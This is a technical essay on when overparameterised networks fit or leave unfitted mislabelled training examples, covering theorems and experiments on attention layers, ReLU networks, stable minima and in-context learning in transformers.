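Training changes the matrix $W$, which combines the query and key weights, and the vector $p$, which acts as the special classification token does in models such as BERT. Sakamoto and Sato fixed the read-out $\nu$, which already gives positive scores to $\mu_{+1}$ and negative scores to $\mu_{-1}$, so that any memorising would have to happen in the attention weights. They compare the set-up to prompt tuning and LoRA, which adapt a pretrained model by training only a small part of it. The starting weights are small and random, so at first every token gets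 nearly the same attention.

Suppose the read-out gives the relevant token a score of $+1$, the confusing token $-0.1$, the other weakly relevant tokens $+0.1$ and the irrelevant tokens roughly 0. If the recorded label is $+1$, attention to the relevant token fits it easily. If the label has been flipped to $-1$, the output must be negative, and only the confusing token has a clearly negative score. If attention is split between the relevant and confusing tokens, the output is negative only when the relevant token gets less than 1/11 of the attention.

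### What the theorem says about each signal strength

The theorem assumes that $d$ is large compared with $n$, the signal is not too weak, the steps are small, and the share of flipped labels is below some unspecified constant. Its conclusions hold with high probability over the random draw of the data and starting weights.

If $\text{SNR}^2$ is well above $1/n$, there is a training step at which the network fits every correctly labelled example and none of the mislabelled ones. At that step, its error on new, correctly labelled inputs is close to zero.

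If $\text{SNR}^2$ is well below $1/n$, there is a step at which the network fits the whole training set, including the flipped labels, and its error on new inputs is again close to zero. This is called benign overfitting. The training time needed includes an extra factor of $e^{1/(n\,\text{SNR}^2)}$. When $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is 0.1, that factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, though the theorem leaves the constants unspecified.

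"Well above" means that the ratio of $\text{SNR}^2$ to $1/n$ grows without bound as the problem gets larger, and "well below" means that it shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what happens at a ratio of 4 or 0.5.

Overfitting becomes harmful when the signal is weaker still. The theorem requires $\text{SNR}^2$ to be at least of order $d^{-1/4}$. Once $\text{SNR}^2$ falls well below $d^{-1/2}$, chance overlaps between noise vectors outweigh the signal, and the network can hardly learn which token carries the class. Sakamoto and Sato make this point in a remark but do not prove it as a theorem, and neither the theorem nor the remark covers the range between $d^{-1/2}$ and $d^{-1/4}$. The theorem's benign regime lies between $d^{-1/4}$ and $1/n$, so it exists only if $d$ is well above $n^4$. With 20 examples, $d$ must exceed 160,000, up to constants.

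### Why the threshold is at $1/n$

The attention a token receives depends on its score $x_t^\top W^\top p$, which is the sum of a signal part and a noise part. All examples of a class share the same signal, but each noise vector occurs in only one example and is nearly perpendicular to the others when $d$ is large.

In one training step, an example changes the attention score of a vector it contains by an amount proportional to the squared length of that vector, with the usual weight of $1/n$. The signal gets such a push from about half of all the examples, so its score changes by an amount proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$. A noise vector gets a push only from its own example, so its score changes in proportion to $\sigma^2 d/n$. The ratio of the two is

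$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2 d/n} = n\,\text{SNR}^2$$

For a correctly labelled example, learning the signal and learning the example's noise both increase attention on the relevant token. For a mislabelled example, they have opposite effects. Its own gradient lowers attention on the relevant token, because that token's score has the wrong sign for the recorded label. But the correctly labelled majority determines how the signal changes and strengthens it, so the mislabelled example can lower this attention only through its private noise vectors. When $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is large, the signal grows too fast for the noise to counteract, and the network attends to the relevant token in every example. It then predicts the true class for the mislabelled examples, leaving their recorded labels unfitted.

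Both changes are also proportional to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the attention on the relevant token. This factor falls from 0.25 at $s = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $s = 0.99$, so an example influences the weights less as its attention saturates.

One effect is that attention sharpens very slowly. Let $\Lambda$ be the gap between the relevant token's attention score and those of the other tokens, and suppose for simplicity that the others are all equal. Then

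$$s(1-s) = \frac{1}{2 + 2\cosh(\Lambda - \log(T-1))}$$

If each step adds $c\,s(1-s)$ to $\Lambda$, the quantity $2\Lambda + 2\sinh(\Lambda - \log(T-1))$ grows by about $c$ per step. The proof uses the same function with $\log T$ in place of $\log(T-1)$. Since $\sinh$ grows exponentially, $\Lambda$ grows only logarithmically in the number of steps. Once $\Lambda$ is large, doubling the number of steps adds about 0.7 to it.

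Saturation could also let the mislabelled minority determine the direction of the signal's update. Each example's contribution is scaled by $s(1-s)$. Suppose 95 correctly labelled examples have reached $s = 0.9999$ while 5 mislabelled ones are still at 0.5. The 95 contribute $95 \times 0.0001$, or about 0.01, and the 5 contribute $5 \times 0.25 = 1.25$ in the opposite direction. Much of the proof shows that this imbalance does not arise during the steps it covers, because $s(1-s)$ differs by at most a constant factor between examples.

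When $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is small, the private noise dominates instead. In the mislabelled examples, attention first leaves the relevant token and then moves to the confusing token, more slowly by a factor of about $\rho$ because the confusing token's read-out score is small. The signal keeps growing because most labels are right, but its attention score is only about $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ times the logarithm of the training time. A new input has noise that was not in the training data, so the network can classify it only once the signal's score is large enough to stand out from that noise, which takes a training time of order $e^{1/(n\,\text{SNR}^2)}$. The network therefore fits its training data early and generalises much later, a delay known as grokking.

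The same calculation applies to a correctly labelled but atypical example whose strongest token points to the other class, such as a negative film review that opens with praise. The network would leave that example unfitted too. But if a signal occurs in only one example, no majority pushes its attention the other way. The two classes in the model are equally common, so the theorem provides no evidence that attention layers leave rare examples unfitted.

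### How high the floor is

At the step the theorem describes, each mislabelled example has a loss of at least $\log 2$. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the average training loss is at least $0.2 \times 0.693$, or about 0.139, even if the loss on all other examples is zero.

The actual loss is higher. With the scores above, nearly all the attention goes to a token with a score of 1 on the wrong side, so the loss on a mislabelled example is $\log(1+e)$, about 1.31.

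A separate floor comes from the frozen read-out. Sakamoto and Sato keep $\nu$ short enough that no token score exceeds some constant $c$ in size. The output is a weighted average of these scores, so it cannot exceed $c$ either, and the loss on every example is at least

$$\log(1+e^{-c})$$

at every step, however long training runs. For $c=1$ this is 0.31. This floor does last for ever, but it applies to correctly labelled examples as well, and it reflects a limit of the model rather than anything about how training proceeds. A longer read-out would lower it. Sakamoto and Sato avoid a long one because it would leave correctly labelled examples with almost no gradient from the start, and the network would then hardly learn the signal.

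The frozen read-out especially limits how well the network can fit mislabelled examples. The best attention can do is put all its weight on the confusing token, which has a score of $-0.1$. The recorded label then gets a probability of 0.525, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 0.644. So even in the benign regime the network only just fits the wrong labels, and their loss never gets close to zero. With 20% of labels wrong and all scores as above, the average loss would be about 0.51 if the network fitted none of the mislabelled examples and 0.38 if it fitted them all.

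### How long the mislabelled examples stay unfitted

The theorem states only that a suitable step exists. Its proof, by induction from step 0 to a step $T_1$, also shows that the weights stay close to their initial size throughout and that the attention gap $\Lambda$ keeps growing at a known rate in every example, including mislabelled ones. By step $T_1$, the relevant token has nearly all the attention in every example.

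The argument works for any $T_1$ of the right order, so if the problem is large enough, the mislabelled examples stay unfitted from the time their attention settles on the relevant token until any fixed multiple of that time. Sakamoto and Sato do not prove that training converges in this regime or that the mislabelled examples remain unfitted in the limit. Their analysis of the benign regime does extend to exponentially long training.

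The attention layer leaves mislabelled examples unfitted even though it has enough parameters to fit them. Attention weights would fit the whole training set if they pointed along the sum of one noise vector from each example, taken from the relevant token if the label is right and from the confusing token if it is wrong. Because the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, this sum has a large inner product with the chosen token in every example and a small one with the other tokens. As in the ReLU regression problem of Boursier and Flammarion, training does not reach the weights that fit all the data, at least during the period the proof covers.

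A rough calculation with the same update rules suggests that the mislabelled examples would not stay unfitted forever. Their private noise always keeps their attention gap slightly smaller than that of correctly labelled examples. Once attention is close to saturation, each extra unit of gap shrinks $s(1-s)$ by a factor of $e$, so the examples with the smaller gap get larger updates, and the difference compounds. If only the shared signal and the private noise affect the updates, the mislabelled minority eventually gains more influence on the signal than the majority, and its attention starts to move back. The time this takes grows exponentially with $n\,\text{SNR}^2$. The calculation leaves out the weakly relevant tokens and any change in the overall size of the weights, so it gives a reason to doubt that the floor is permanent but doesn't prove that it is temporary.

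### Three runs on synthetic data

Sakamoto and Sato trained the same model on 20 examples of eight tokens each, with $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a 20% chance of a flipped label. Only the dimension and the length of the signal changed between the three runs, so $1/n$ is 0.05 in all of them.

| Dimension $d$ | Signal length | $\text{SNR}^2$ | $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
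|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In the run with the strongest signal, the network fitted 16 of the 20 examples, the share expected to be correctly labelled at this noise level. The attention plots for that run show the network selecting the relevant token in both a correctly labelled example and a mislabelled one.

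In the middle run, the network fitted every label, even though $\text{SNR}^2$ was four times $1/n$. Taken literally, the threshold implies that the wrong labels should have stayed unfitted. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives the boundary only up to constants, but it means that $1/n$ isn't precise enough to predict the outcome of a particular run near the boundary.

With the weakest signal, $\text{SNR}^2$ is also below $d^{-1/2} = 0.014$, so based on the remark, we should expect harmful overfitting. The signal in the confusing token has a length of only 0.5 in this run, less than the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. A pure-noise token can then easily have a more useful score than the confusing token, and the network did sometimes fit a wrong label by attending to an irrelevant token.

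A larger set of runs gives better evidence for the form of the threshold. These runs varied the dimension $d$ and the signal length $\|\mu\|$ over a grid and trained for 1,000 steps. The boundary between low and high training loss roughly followed a curve on which $d$ is proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$, as the theory predicts for a fixed number of examples $n$. The runs do not test how the boundary depends on $n$.

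Sakamoto and Sato repeated the three runs with a complete one-layer transformer encoder, which adds a feed-forward layer, normalisation and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and trained all of it. Training accuracy was 1.0 in all three runs, while test accuracy was 0.49 with the weakest signal, 0.99 in the middle run and 1.0 with the strongest. So with the strongest signal, the full encoder fitted the mislabelled examples that the attention-only model had left unfitted, and it still classified new inputs perfectly. Sakamoto and Sato attribute this to the encoder's larger capacity. The encoder can also increase the scale of its output and store noise in the feed-forward layer, neither of which the attention-only model can do.

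### Fine-tuning ViT and BERT

They also tested a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) on four image datasets and pretrained BERT on two text datasets. After training a classifier on correctly labelled data, they reset the query and key weights in the last attention layer and trained only these for 2,000 passes through a small dataset in which 10% of the labels were wrong. The figures are averages over three runs.

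| Dataset | Training loss, $n=20$ | $n=200$ | $n=1{,}000$ | Test accuracy (%), $n=20$ | $n=200$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (X-rays) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| BreastMNIST (ultrasound) | 0.07 | 0.14 | – | 74.1 | 77.1 | – |
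| AG-news (news topics) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.6 | 82.2 | 77.6 |
| TREC (question types) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 |

At a fixed SNR, the theorem predicts that a network will fit the wrong labels when $n$ is small and leave them unfitted when $n$ is large. On CIFAR-10 and TREC, training loss rises with the number of examples, which matches this pattern.

The table gives only average losses, but with the $\log 2$ bound we can use them to limit the number of errors. About 100 of the 1,000 examples have wrong labels. An average loss of 0.05 on TREC means at most about 72 examples are misclassified, so the network must have fitted some of the wrong labels. The limit is about 43 on MNIST and at most 7 on AG-news. On CIFAR-10, the loss of 0.12 is high enough that the network could have left all the mislabelled photographs unfitted, but the average does not show that it did.

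With no flipped labels, the training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.00 at every size, so the 0.12 is due to the wrong labels. With 20% of labels wrong and 1,000 examples, the training loss rose to 0.33, while test accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.2%. Of all the datasets, this result comes closest to the regime in which the network learns the pattern without fitting the wrong labels. BreastMNIST had training losses of 0.08 and 0.12 even with correct labels, so its high loss in the table is weak evidence about the effect of label noise.

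Overfitting was harmful on AG-news. The network fitted nearly all the training examples. With 1,000 examples, test accuracy fell from 85.5% with correct labels to 77.6% with 10% of labels wrong and 69.6% with 20% wrong.

These experiments cannot show that competition between signal and noise causes the high losses. In the theoretical model, every input has a confusing token that attention can use to fit a flipped label. But a real photograph of a ship may have no patch whose frozen value vector points towards "frog", and then no setting of the attention weights could fit the label "frog". The last layer's query and key matrices contain about 1.2 million weights, far more than there are examples, but they can only re-weight what the frozen layers provide. A larger dataset with more wrong labels would also give this more chances to happen. Separating the two explanations would require finding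 weights that fit the mislabelled images or showing that none exist.

### What changes when the read-out learns too

Three other theorems about attention have a boundary at the same signal strength, $\text{SNR}^2$ of order $1/n$, but in all three the network fits its training data on both sides of the boundary.

Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, study nearly the same model with flipped labels, but train the read-out together with the attention vector $p$. Their relevant token is pure signal, and all the other tokens are noise orthogonal to it. When the SNR is at least a certain multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the network fits every example after only two steps of gradient descent, and its error on new, correctly labelled inputs approaches zero as $n$ and $d$ grow. Two steps are enough only if the step size is within a narrow range of large values,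 and smaller step sizes require more steps.

The difference arises in the first step. Training starts with the read-out and $p$ both at zero. The gradient for $p$ is proportional to the read-out, so the first step changes only the read-out, adding each example's average token multiplied by its recorded label. Each noise token's score then has the same sign as its own example's recorded label, even if that label is wrong. In the second step, attention in a mislabelled example shifts to these noise tokens. With two tokens per input and $n\,\text{SNR}^2 = 36$, the signal token keeps at most 1/37 of the attention in a mislabelled example and at least half in a correctly labelled one. In the model of Sakamoto and Sato, the read-out is frozen and cannot adapt to the noise, so a noise token's score agrees with a wrong label only by chance, as it sometimes did in their run with the weakest signal.

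Magen and colleagues also analyse the smallest weights that fit the whole training set with a given margin, regardless of how training would find them. These solutions generalise when the SNR is above order $1/\sqrt{n}$ and overfit harmfully when it is below. Because they fit every label by definition, we cannot use them to determine whether gradient descent would leave some unfitted.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, train the query, key and value matrices of a simplified vision transformer and fix only the final output vector. All the labels are correct, so overfitting here means relying on the noise tokens of the training images. The training loss reaches any target $\epsilon$ in a time proportional to $1/\epsilon$ on both sides of the threshold, because the output can grow with the value matrix. Training the value matrix therefore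 removes the permanent floor of $\log(1+e^{-c})$ on the training loss. The test loss is close to zero above the threshold, but below it stays larger than a positive constant.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, add flipped labels to a similar model and bound the test error separately for the start, middle and end of training. Above the threshold, the training loss falls to any target and the bound on the test error approaches the share of flipped labels. This is weak evidence about mislabelled examples for two reasons. First, the paper describes the final linear layer as learnable but gives update rules only for the query, key and value matrices. Second, its definition of the data ties the signal to the recorded label rather than the true one. Read literally, this means the signal in a "mislabelled" example agrees with its label, so the network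 could fit every flipped label from the signal without memorising anything.

| Theorem | Parts that learn | Flipped labels | $\text{SNR}^2$ well above $1/n$ | $\text{SNR}^2$ well below $1/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and Sato | Query-key matrix, $p$ | Yes | Mislabelled examples unfitted, low test error | All fitted, low test error after very long training |
| Magen and colleagues | Read-out, $p$ | Yes | All fitted, low test error | Harmful for the smallest weights that fit everything |
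| Jiang and colleagues | Query, key, value | No | All fitted, low test error | All fitted, high test error |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Query, key, value | Yes, but tied to the signal | All fitted, low test error | All fitted, high test error |

The threshold is the same in all four analyses because each compares a signal that many examples reinforce with noise that occurs in only one example. The effect of crossing it depends on how the network can use the noise. If the read-out or value matrix is trained, the network can associate an example's noise with its recorded label, so it can fit a wrong label however strong the signal is. The strength of the signal then determines whether the network also learns the class. If the read-out is frozen and already recognises the classes, the network classifies new inputs correctly on both sides of the threshold, and the strength of the signal determines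 whether it fits the wrong labels.

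## Can a network with more parameters than data settle without fitting the data?

Sakamoto and Sato's proof covers only a limited period of an attention layer's training, so it doesn't establish whether the mislabelled examples stay unfitted permanently. In Boursier and Flammarion's regression problem, where the network has one hidden layer and no attention, the noise does stay unfitted permanently. Most earlier theorems about very wide networks suggested that such networks would fit their training data.

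### Why theorists expected wide networks to fit everything

If the weights $\varphi$ stay close to their starting values $\varphi_0$, a straight-line approximation describes the network's output well:

$$f(x;\varphi) \approx f(x;\varphi_0) + \nabla f(x;\varphi_0)\cdot(\varphi-\varphi_0)$$

In a very wide network, tiny changes to each weight can add up to a large change in the output, so with large enough starting weights the approximation can hold throughout training. Theorists call this the kernel regime. Training then amounts to linear regression, with the gradients at the start as the inputs. Let $r$ be the list of errors (prediction minus target) on the $n$ examples, and let $K$ be the $n \times n$ table whose entries are the dot products of the examples' gradients. Under gradient descent with tiny steps on half the mean squared error,

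$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}Kr$$

The part of $r$ along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$ shrinks as $e^{-\kappa t/n}$. If all the eigenvalues are positive, every error goes to zero, whether the label is right or wrong, though some may take a very long time.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* gives a guarantee of this family for a model with real softmax attention. The model has $m$ attention heads, each with a fixed query and one feed-forward unit of its own. After every step, the algorithm pulls the weights back if they have strayed more than a set distance from where they started. After $\tau$ steps, the mean squared error on the training set is at most of order

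$$\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{\tau}} + \sqrt{\frac{D\log(n/\delta)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{D^3}{m}}$$

where $D$ is the number of coordinates per token plus a term logarithmic in $m$, and $\delta$ is a small allowed chance of failure. The number of heads needed for a given average error grows only with $\log n$, which doubles between a thousand examples and a million. An earlier theorem of this kind needed a width that grows with $n^2$.

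But guaranteeing that no example is off by more than 1 requires a mean squared error below $1/n$. By the same bound, this takes about $n^2 \log n$ heads and $n^2$ steps, ignoring factors of $D$.

The bigger restriction is that the theorem assumes the labels come exactly from a function that an infinitely wide version of the model can represent near its starting weights, with a fixed limit on the function's size. If they don't, the bound gains an extra term, the largest error that the best function in that class makes on any training example. Fitting independent noise on $n$ examples generally takes a function whose size grows with $n$, so the theorem does not guarantee that the transformer will fit mislabelled examples. The supporting experiment also used clean labels, generated by a function from the assumed class. With 5,000 examples and between 8 and 256 heads, the lowest training loss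 fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$, as predicted.

Another line of work looked at the minima themselves. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2021), in *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied a two-layer classifier with at least one more unit than there are examples and a penalty on large weights. They proved that every local minimum has a training error of at most

$$\frac{\lambda_0 + 2E}{\ell'(0)\,\gamma n}$$

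Here $\lambda_0$ sets the strength of the penalty, $\ell'(0)$ is the slope of the loss at zero (one half for the logistic loss), and $E$ is the number of examples that some reference network fails to classify with margin $\gamma$. For a million examples, $\lambda_0 = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound is 2% if $E = 0$. It rises to 42% if $E$ is 1% of the examples, so even this theorem allows many examples to go unfitted.

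### Units turn before they grow

The kernel regime needs starting weights that are large enough for small relative changes to matter. With very small starting weights, training takes a different course. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$h(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x)$$

Unit $j$ is active on an example if $w_j \cdot x > 0$, and otherwise contributes nothing. On half the mean squared error, gradient descent with tiny steps gives

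$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = a_j D_j, \qquad \frac{da_j}{dt} = w_j\cdot D_j, \qquad D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k:\,w_j\cdot x_k>0}(y_k - h(x_k))\,x_k$$

At the start $h$ is almost zero, so the pull $D_j$ depends only on the labels and on which examples activate the unit. As long as those stay the same, the alignment $c = w_j\cdot D_j/(a_j\|D_j\|)$, which is the cosine of the angle between $w_j$ and $D_j$ when $w_j$ and $a_j$ are equally large and $a_j$ is positive, follows

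$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \|D_j\|(1-c^2)$$

This equation does not depend on the size of the starting weights. Dividing it by the growth rate of $a_j$ shows that $1-c^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/a_j^2$. A unit that starts at right angles to its pull therefore reaches an alignment of 0.995 by the time $a_j$ has grown tenfold. If the starting weights are small enough, the network's output is still negligible at that point. Units with a negative $a_j$ turn to point directly away from $D_j$.

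Maennel and colleagues described this early alignment in 2018 with heuristic arguments. Boursier and Flammarion proved a version of it in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (2024). Their proof holds for a definite starting scale that depends on the data but not on the number of units, so it also covers infinitely wide networks.

They also found a dataset of three points on which early alignment does lasting damage. The inputs are about $-1$, 0 and 1, the targets are about 1, 0 and 1, and each input has a constant second coordinate of 1 so that the units can have an offset. Two units can fit this V shape exactly, one rising to the left of zero and one to the right. But early in training, a unit that is active on all three points is pulled in the direction of the average of target times input, roughly $(0, 2/3)$. All positive units end up pointing that way,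 except some that are inactive on all three points and never move. The units that point that way are active on all three points, so the network is a straight line across the data and can't fit the V.

The best line is flat, at a height of $2/3$. It misses the outer points by $1/3$ and the middle one by $2/3$, so the loss is $1/9$. Training converges to this solution, and adding units does not help. Fitting the V requires a unit that is active on only one side, and none remain after alignment.

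This seems to contradict a 2018 theorem by Chizat and Bach that infinitely wide two-layer networks reach a global minimum. Their argument requires the units to keep covering every direction, so that some unit can always grow in a way that lowers the loss. Smooth activation functions preserve this coverage, but ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, can lose it when the dataset is finite.

The three-point trap relies on each output weight starting at least as large as the weights feeding the unit, which stops the output weight from changing sign. Without that condition, the network reaches zero loss on the three points. A network of leaky ReLU units, which pass a small signal when inactive, also reaches zero loss if it is wide enough for its starting scale. But in a larger experiment by Boursier and Flammarion, a network without the condition on the starting weights still got stuck.

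### The optimisation threshold

Boursier and Flammarion then moved to noisy data of any size. Each target is $y_k = x_k\cdot\beta^* + \eta_k$, a linear function of $d$ coordinates plus independent noise. The three-point dataset had one direction for the positive units to turn to. Here there are two directions in all, for a reason that takes a line to check. If $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely, the half of the inputs that activate a unit has the same average of $xx^\top$ as the other half. With plenty of data the noise averages out, and the pull on every unit is

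$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma\beta^*, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbf{E}[xx^\top]$$

whatever direction the unit started in. Positive units turn towards $\Sigma\beta^*$ and negative units towards $-\Sigma\beta^*$.

With a finite dataset, the pull varies with the unit's direction because different units average over different examples. For pulls of this size, the variation is of order $\sqrt{d^2\log n/n}$. Small datasets give far more variety. If there are no more examples than coordinates and the inputs are mutually orthogonal, the number of possible directions is of order $2^n$.

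The next phase is growth. All positive units are now active on the same examples, those with $x_k\cdot\beta^* \geq 0$, so they act as a single unit, and on those examples the network is linear. As the units grow, their combined weight vector moves to the least-squares fit on that half of the data. The negative units do the same on the other half. The network ends up as

$$h(x) = \max(0,\,\beta_+\cdot x) - \max(0,\,-\beta_-\cdot x)$$

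where $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the two least-squares solutions. Since both estimate the same $\beta^*$, the result is very nearly one straight line.

Training stops there because the errors in a least-squares fit, multiplied by their inputs, add up to zero. Over the positive half, that sum is the pull $D_j$ on every positive unit. The individual errors are still large, but the gradient can't reduce them because no unit is left that is active on only some of the examples in its half. The proof shows that the weights converge to a local minimum of this kind. The global minimum has zero loss, since a wide enough network of this type can fit any targets as long as no two inputs are multiples of each other.

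The theorem holds for any number of units, provided that the starting scale is at most of order $1/d$ and that

$$n \gtrsim d^3\log d$$

Boursier and Flammarion call this number of examples the optimisation threshold. The power of 3 comes from the variation in the pull. Every unit must end up on the correct side of every input, and the theorem assumes that every input is at least a margin of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ away from perpendicular to $\beta^*$. Keeping $\sqrt{d^2\log n/n}$ below $1/\sqrt{d}$ requires $n$ above $d^3\log n$.

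That margin is the least natural of the assumptions, and ordinary Gaussian inputs violate it. The target must also be linear, and the inputs must be symmetric around zero, have no heavy tails, and vary by nearly the same amount in every direction. Each output weight must start at least twice as large as the weights feeding its unit, which forces every unit to align.

### The height of the floor

A least-squares fit with $d$ coefficients on $n/2$ examples leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1 - 2d/n)$ per example, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The two halves together therefore give

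$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h(x_k)-y_k)^2 \approx \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{2d}{n}\right)$$

This loss floor is permanent, and it rises towards the full noise variance as the dataset grows. With $d = 5$, $n = 3{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.09$, the floor is 0.0897.

The same calculation gives the effect of a single wrong label. In a least-squares fit, raising one example's label by 1 raises the prediction on that example by its leverage, which here averages $2d/n$. At $n = 3{,}000$ that is 0.0033, so an error of 3 in a label changes the prediction on that example by only 0.01 on average, and the network memorises almost nothing about any one example.

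An example has a leverage of 1 when it has a feature that no other example has. Least squares then fits that example exactly, including its noise, as in Zhou, Ma and Ge's linear model. Boursier and Flammarion's assumptions rule out such features. Their theorem covers noise on inputs that resemble many others, and it gives no reason to think that rare features would go unfitted.

### Ten thousand units and five coordinates

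Boursier and Flammarion ran experiments without the artificial assumptions. They trained networks of 10,000 ReLU units, with 60,000 weights each, on Gaussian inputs with $d = 5$ for 8 million steps of SGD. The networks fitted small training sets completely but predicted new data much worse than least squares. Around $n = 3{,}000$, still with twenty times as many weights as examples, they no longer fitted the training data and came close to the least-squares solution.

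The units' directions also aligned more closely with the least-squares solution when there were more examples. The absolute cosine similarity was above 0.9 for about 31% of the units with 500 examples and for 91% with 5,000.

The result matches the theorem closely but not exactly. At $n = 8{,}000$ the formula gives a floor of 0.0899, while the network reached about 0.082, so it had fitted roughly 9% of the noise. With Gaussian inputs, a few units stay unaligned during the early phase and later grow to fit a few points.

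How the threshold depends on $d$ is less certain. At $d = 10$, the networks no longer fit the training set completely at about 10,000 examples, but did not resemble least squares until about 80,000. These are about 3.3 and 27 times the 3,000 examples at $d = 5$, while the formula $d^3\log d$ predicts a ratio of about 11. Boursier and Flammarion consider the results roughly consistent with $d^3$, but two values of $d$ are too few to determine an exponent.

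Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth activation used in GPT-2, should remove the trap in the limit of infinite width. But with 10,000 units, the GeLU network fit the data worse than the ReLU network and already failed at 500 examples. Boursier and Flammarion suspect this is because GeLU is almost linear near zero, where the small initial weights place every unit. Training with Adam gave similar results. So a guarantee for infinite width may not carry over to a network of 10,000 units.

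### Large steps can also rule out a perfect fit

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation, based on the step size, in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Suppose the loss has curvature $s$ along some direction near a minimum. One step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by $1-\alpha s$. If $s$ exceeds $2/\alpha$, the step overshoots and ends farther from the minimum than it started. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 300 the distance doubles with each step. Gradient descent cannot settle at such a minimum even if it lands right next to it.

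Fitting noise produces these sharp minima. Suppose $n$ inputs are evenly spaced on a line and their labels are pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Neighbouring inputs are about $1/n$ apart and their labels differ by about $\sigma$, so a curve through all the points has slopes of order $\sigma n$. Its slope must change by about that much at most of the $n$ points, so its total bending is of order $\sigma n^2$. Qiao and colleagues prove that the curvature of the loss is at least of the same order as this bending (weighted so that the ends of the input range count for little). A fit of the whole dataset is therefore stable only if the step size is at most of order $1/n^2$, however wide the network is.

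The theorem covers one-dimensional inputs and minima where the loss is smooth. It excludes certain end points without proving where training does go.

Smaller steps would let the network fit the noise if instability were the only obstacle, but they would not help if early alignment had left it at a true local minimum. Boursier and Flammarion took the network trained on 8,000 examples and continued training for 4 million steps, reducing the step size from 0.01 to about $10^{-8}$. The training loss fell from about 0.082 to just over 0.0815 and stayed there.

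This shows that large steps were not holding the network away from a perfect fit. It is weaker evidence that the loss would never fall further, because progress depends on the number of steps times their size, which was 80,000 in the original run and only about 3,300 in the continuation. A slow decrease in the loss could have gone unnoticed. A fresh run with a fixed step of 0.001 also ended near least squares, which is some evidence against this.

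Boursier and Flammarion call the two explanations complementary, and that seems right. Early alignment needs small starting weights and works at any small step size, while the instability argument needs large steps and does not depend on the starting weights. Either could be enough in a given network. Their experiment shows one case where instability was unnecessary, but they leave open which explanation matters in larger models.

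### Transformers that do not memorise their tasks

Boursier and Flammarion cite *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) as evidence from transformers. Each training sequence contains 16 input–output pairs from one noisy regression problem with eight coordinates, and the transformer predicts each output from the pairs before it. This is in-context learning, because the model must infer the problem from the sequence itself. The problem's hidden vector comes from a fixed list of $M$ vectors, called tasks.

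A model that has memorised the list of $M$ tasks can compare the pairs so far with each task and average the tasks, weighted by how well they match. This gives the lowest possible training loss. A model that ignores the list can use ridge regression, a version of least squares that favours small coefficients. Ridge is the best strategy for tasks the model was not trained on.

With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer matched the memorising strategy. With more, its training loss rose above the loss that memorising would have achieved, and it moved towards ridge regression. Doubling the training data brought the model closer to memorising the training tasks when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) of them, but closer to ridge when there were $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more, even though memorising would still have given a lower training loss.

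Raventós and colleagues checked whether the models above the threshold were undertrained. In a smaller transformer with a threshold near $2^{11.5}$ tasks, quadrupling the training to 2 million steps did not move the threshold. For $M$ up to $2^{10}$ tasks, the model first approached ridge and then moved away from it, at a time proportional to about $M^{0.47}$. Under that rule, four times as many tasks should delay the move by a factor of 1.9. For larger $M$, the model had not moved away after 2 million steps, although the rule predicts that it would have by then. They note that every run was finite and used a decaying step size, which could itself stop a model from changing.

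I would not equate this with the ReLU theorem, and the set-ups explain why.

The transformer sees new sequences with new noise throughout training, so it has no fixed set of noisy labels to fit. It does not learn the list of tasks, but those tasks are not rare in Feldman's sense, since each of the 32,768 tasks came up about 3,900 times in the standard run of 128 million sequences. The benefit of memorising the tasks also shrinks as the list grows, because a long enough list of random tasks is almost the same as the full range of possible tasks, for which ridge regression is optimal.

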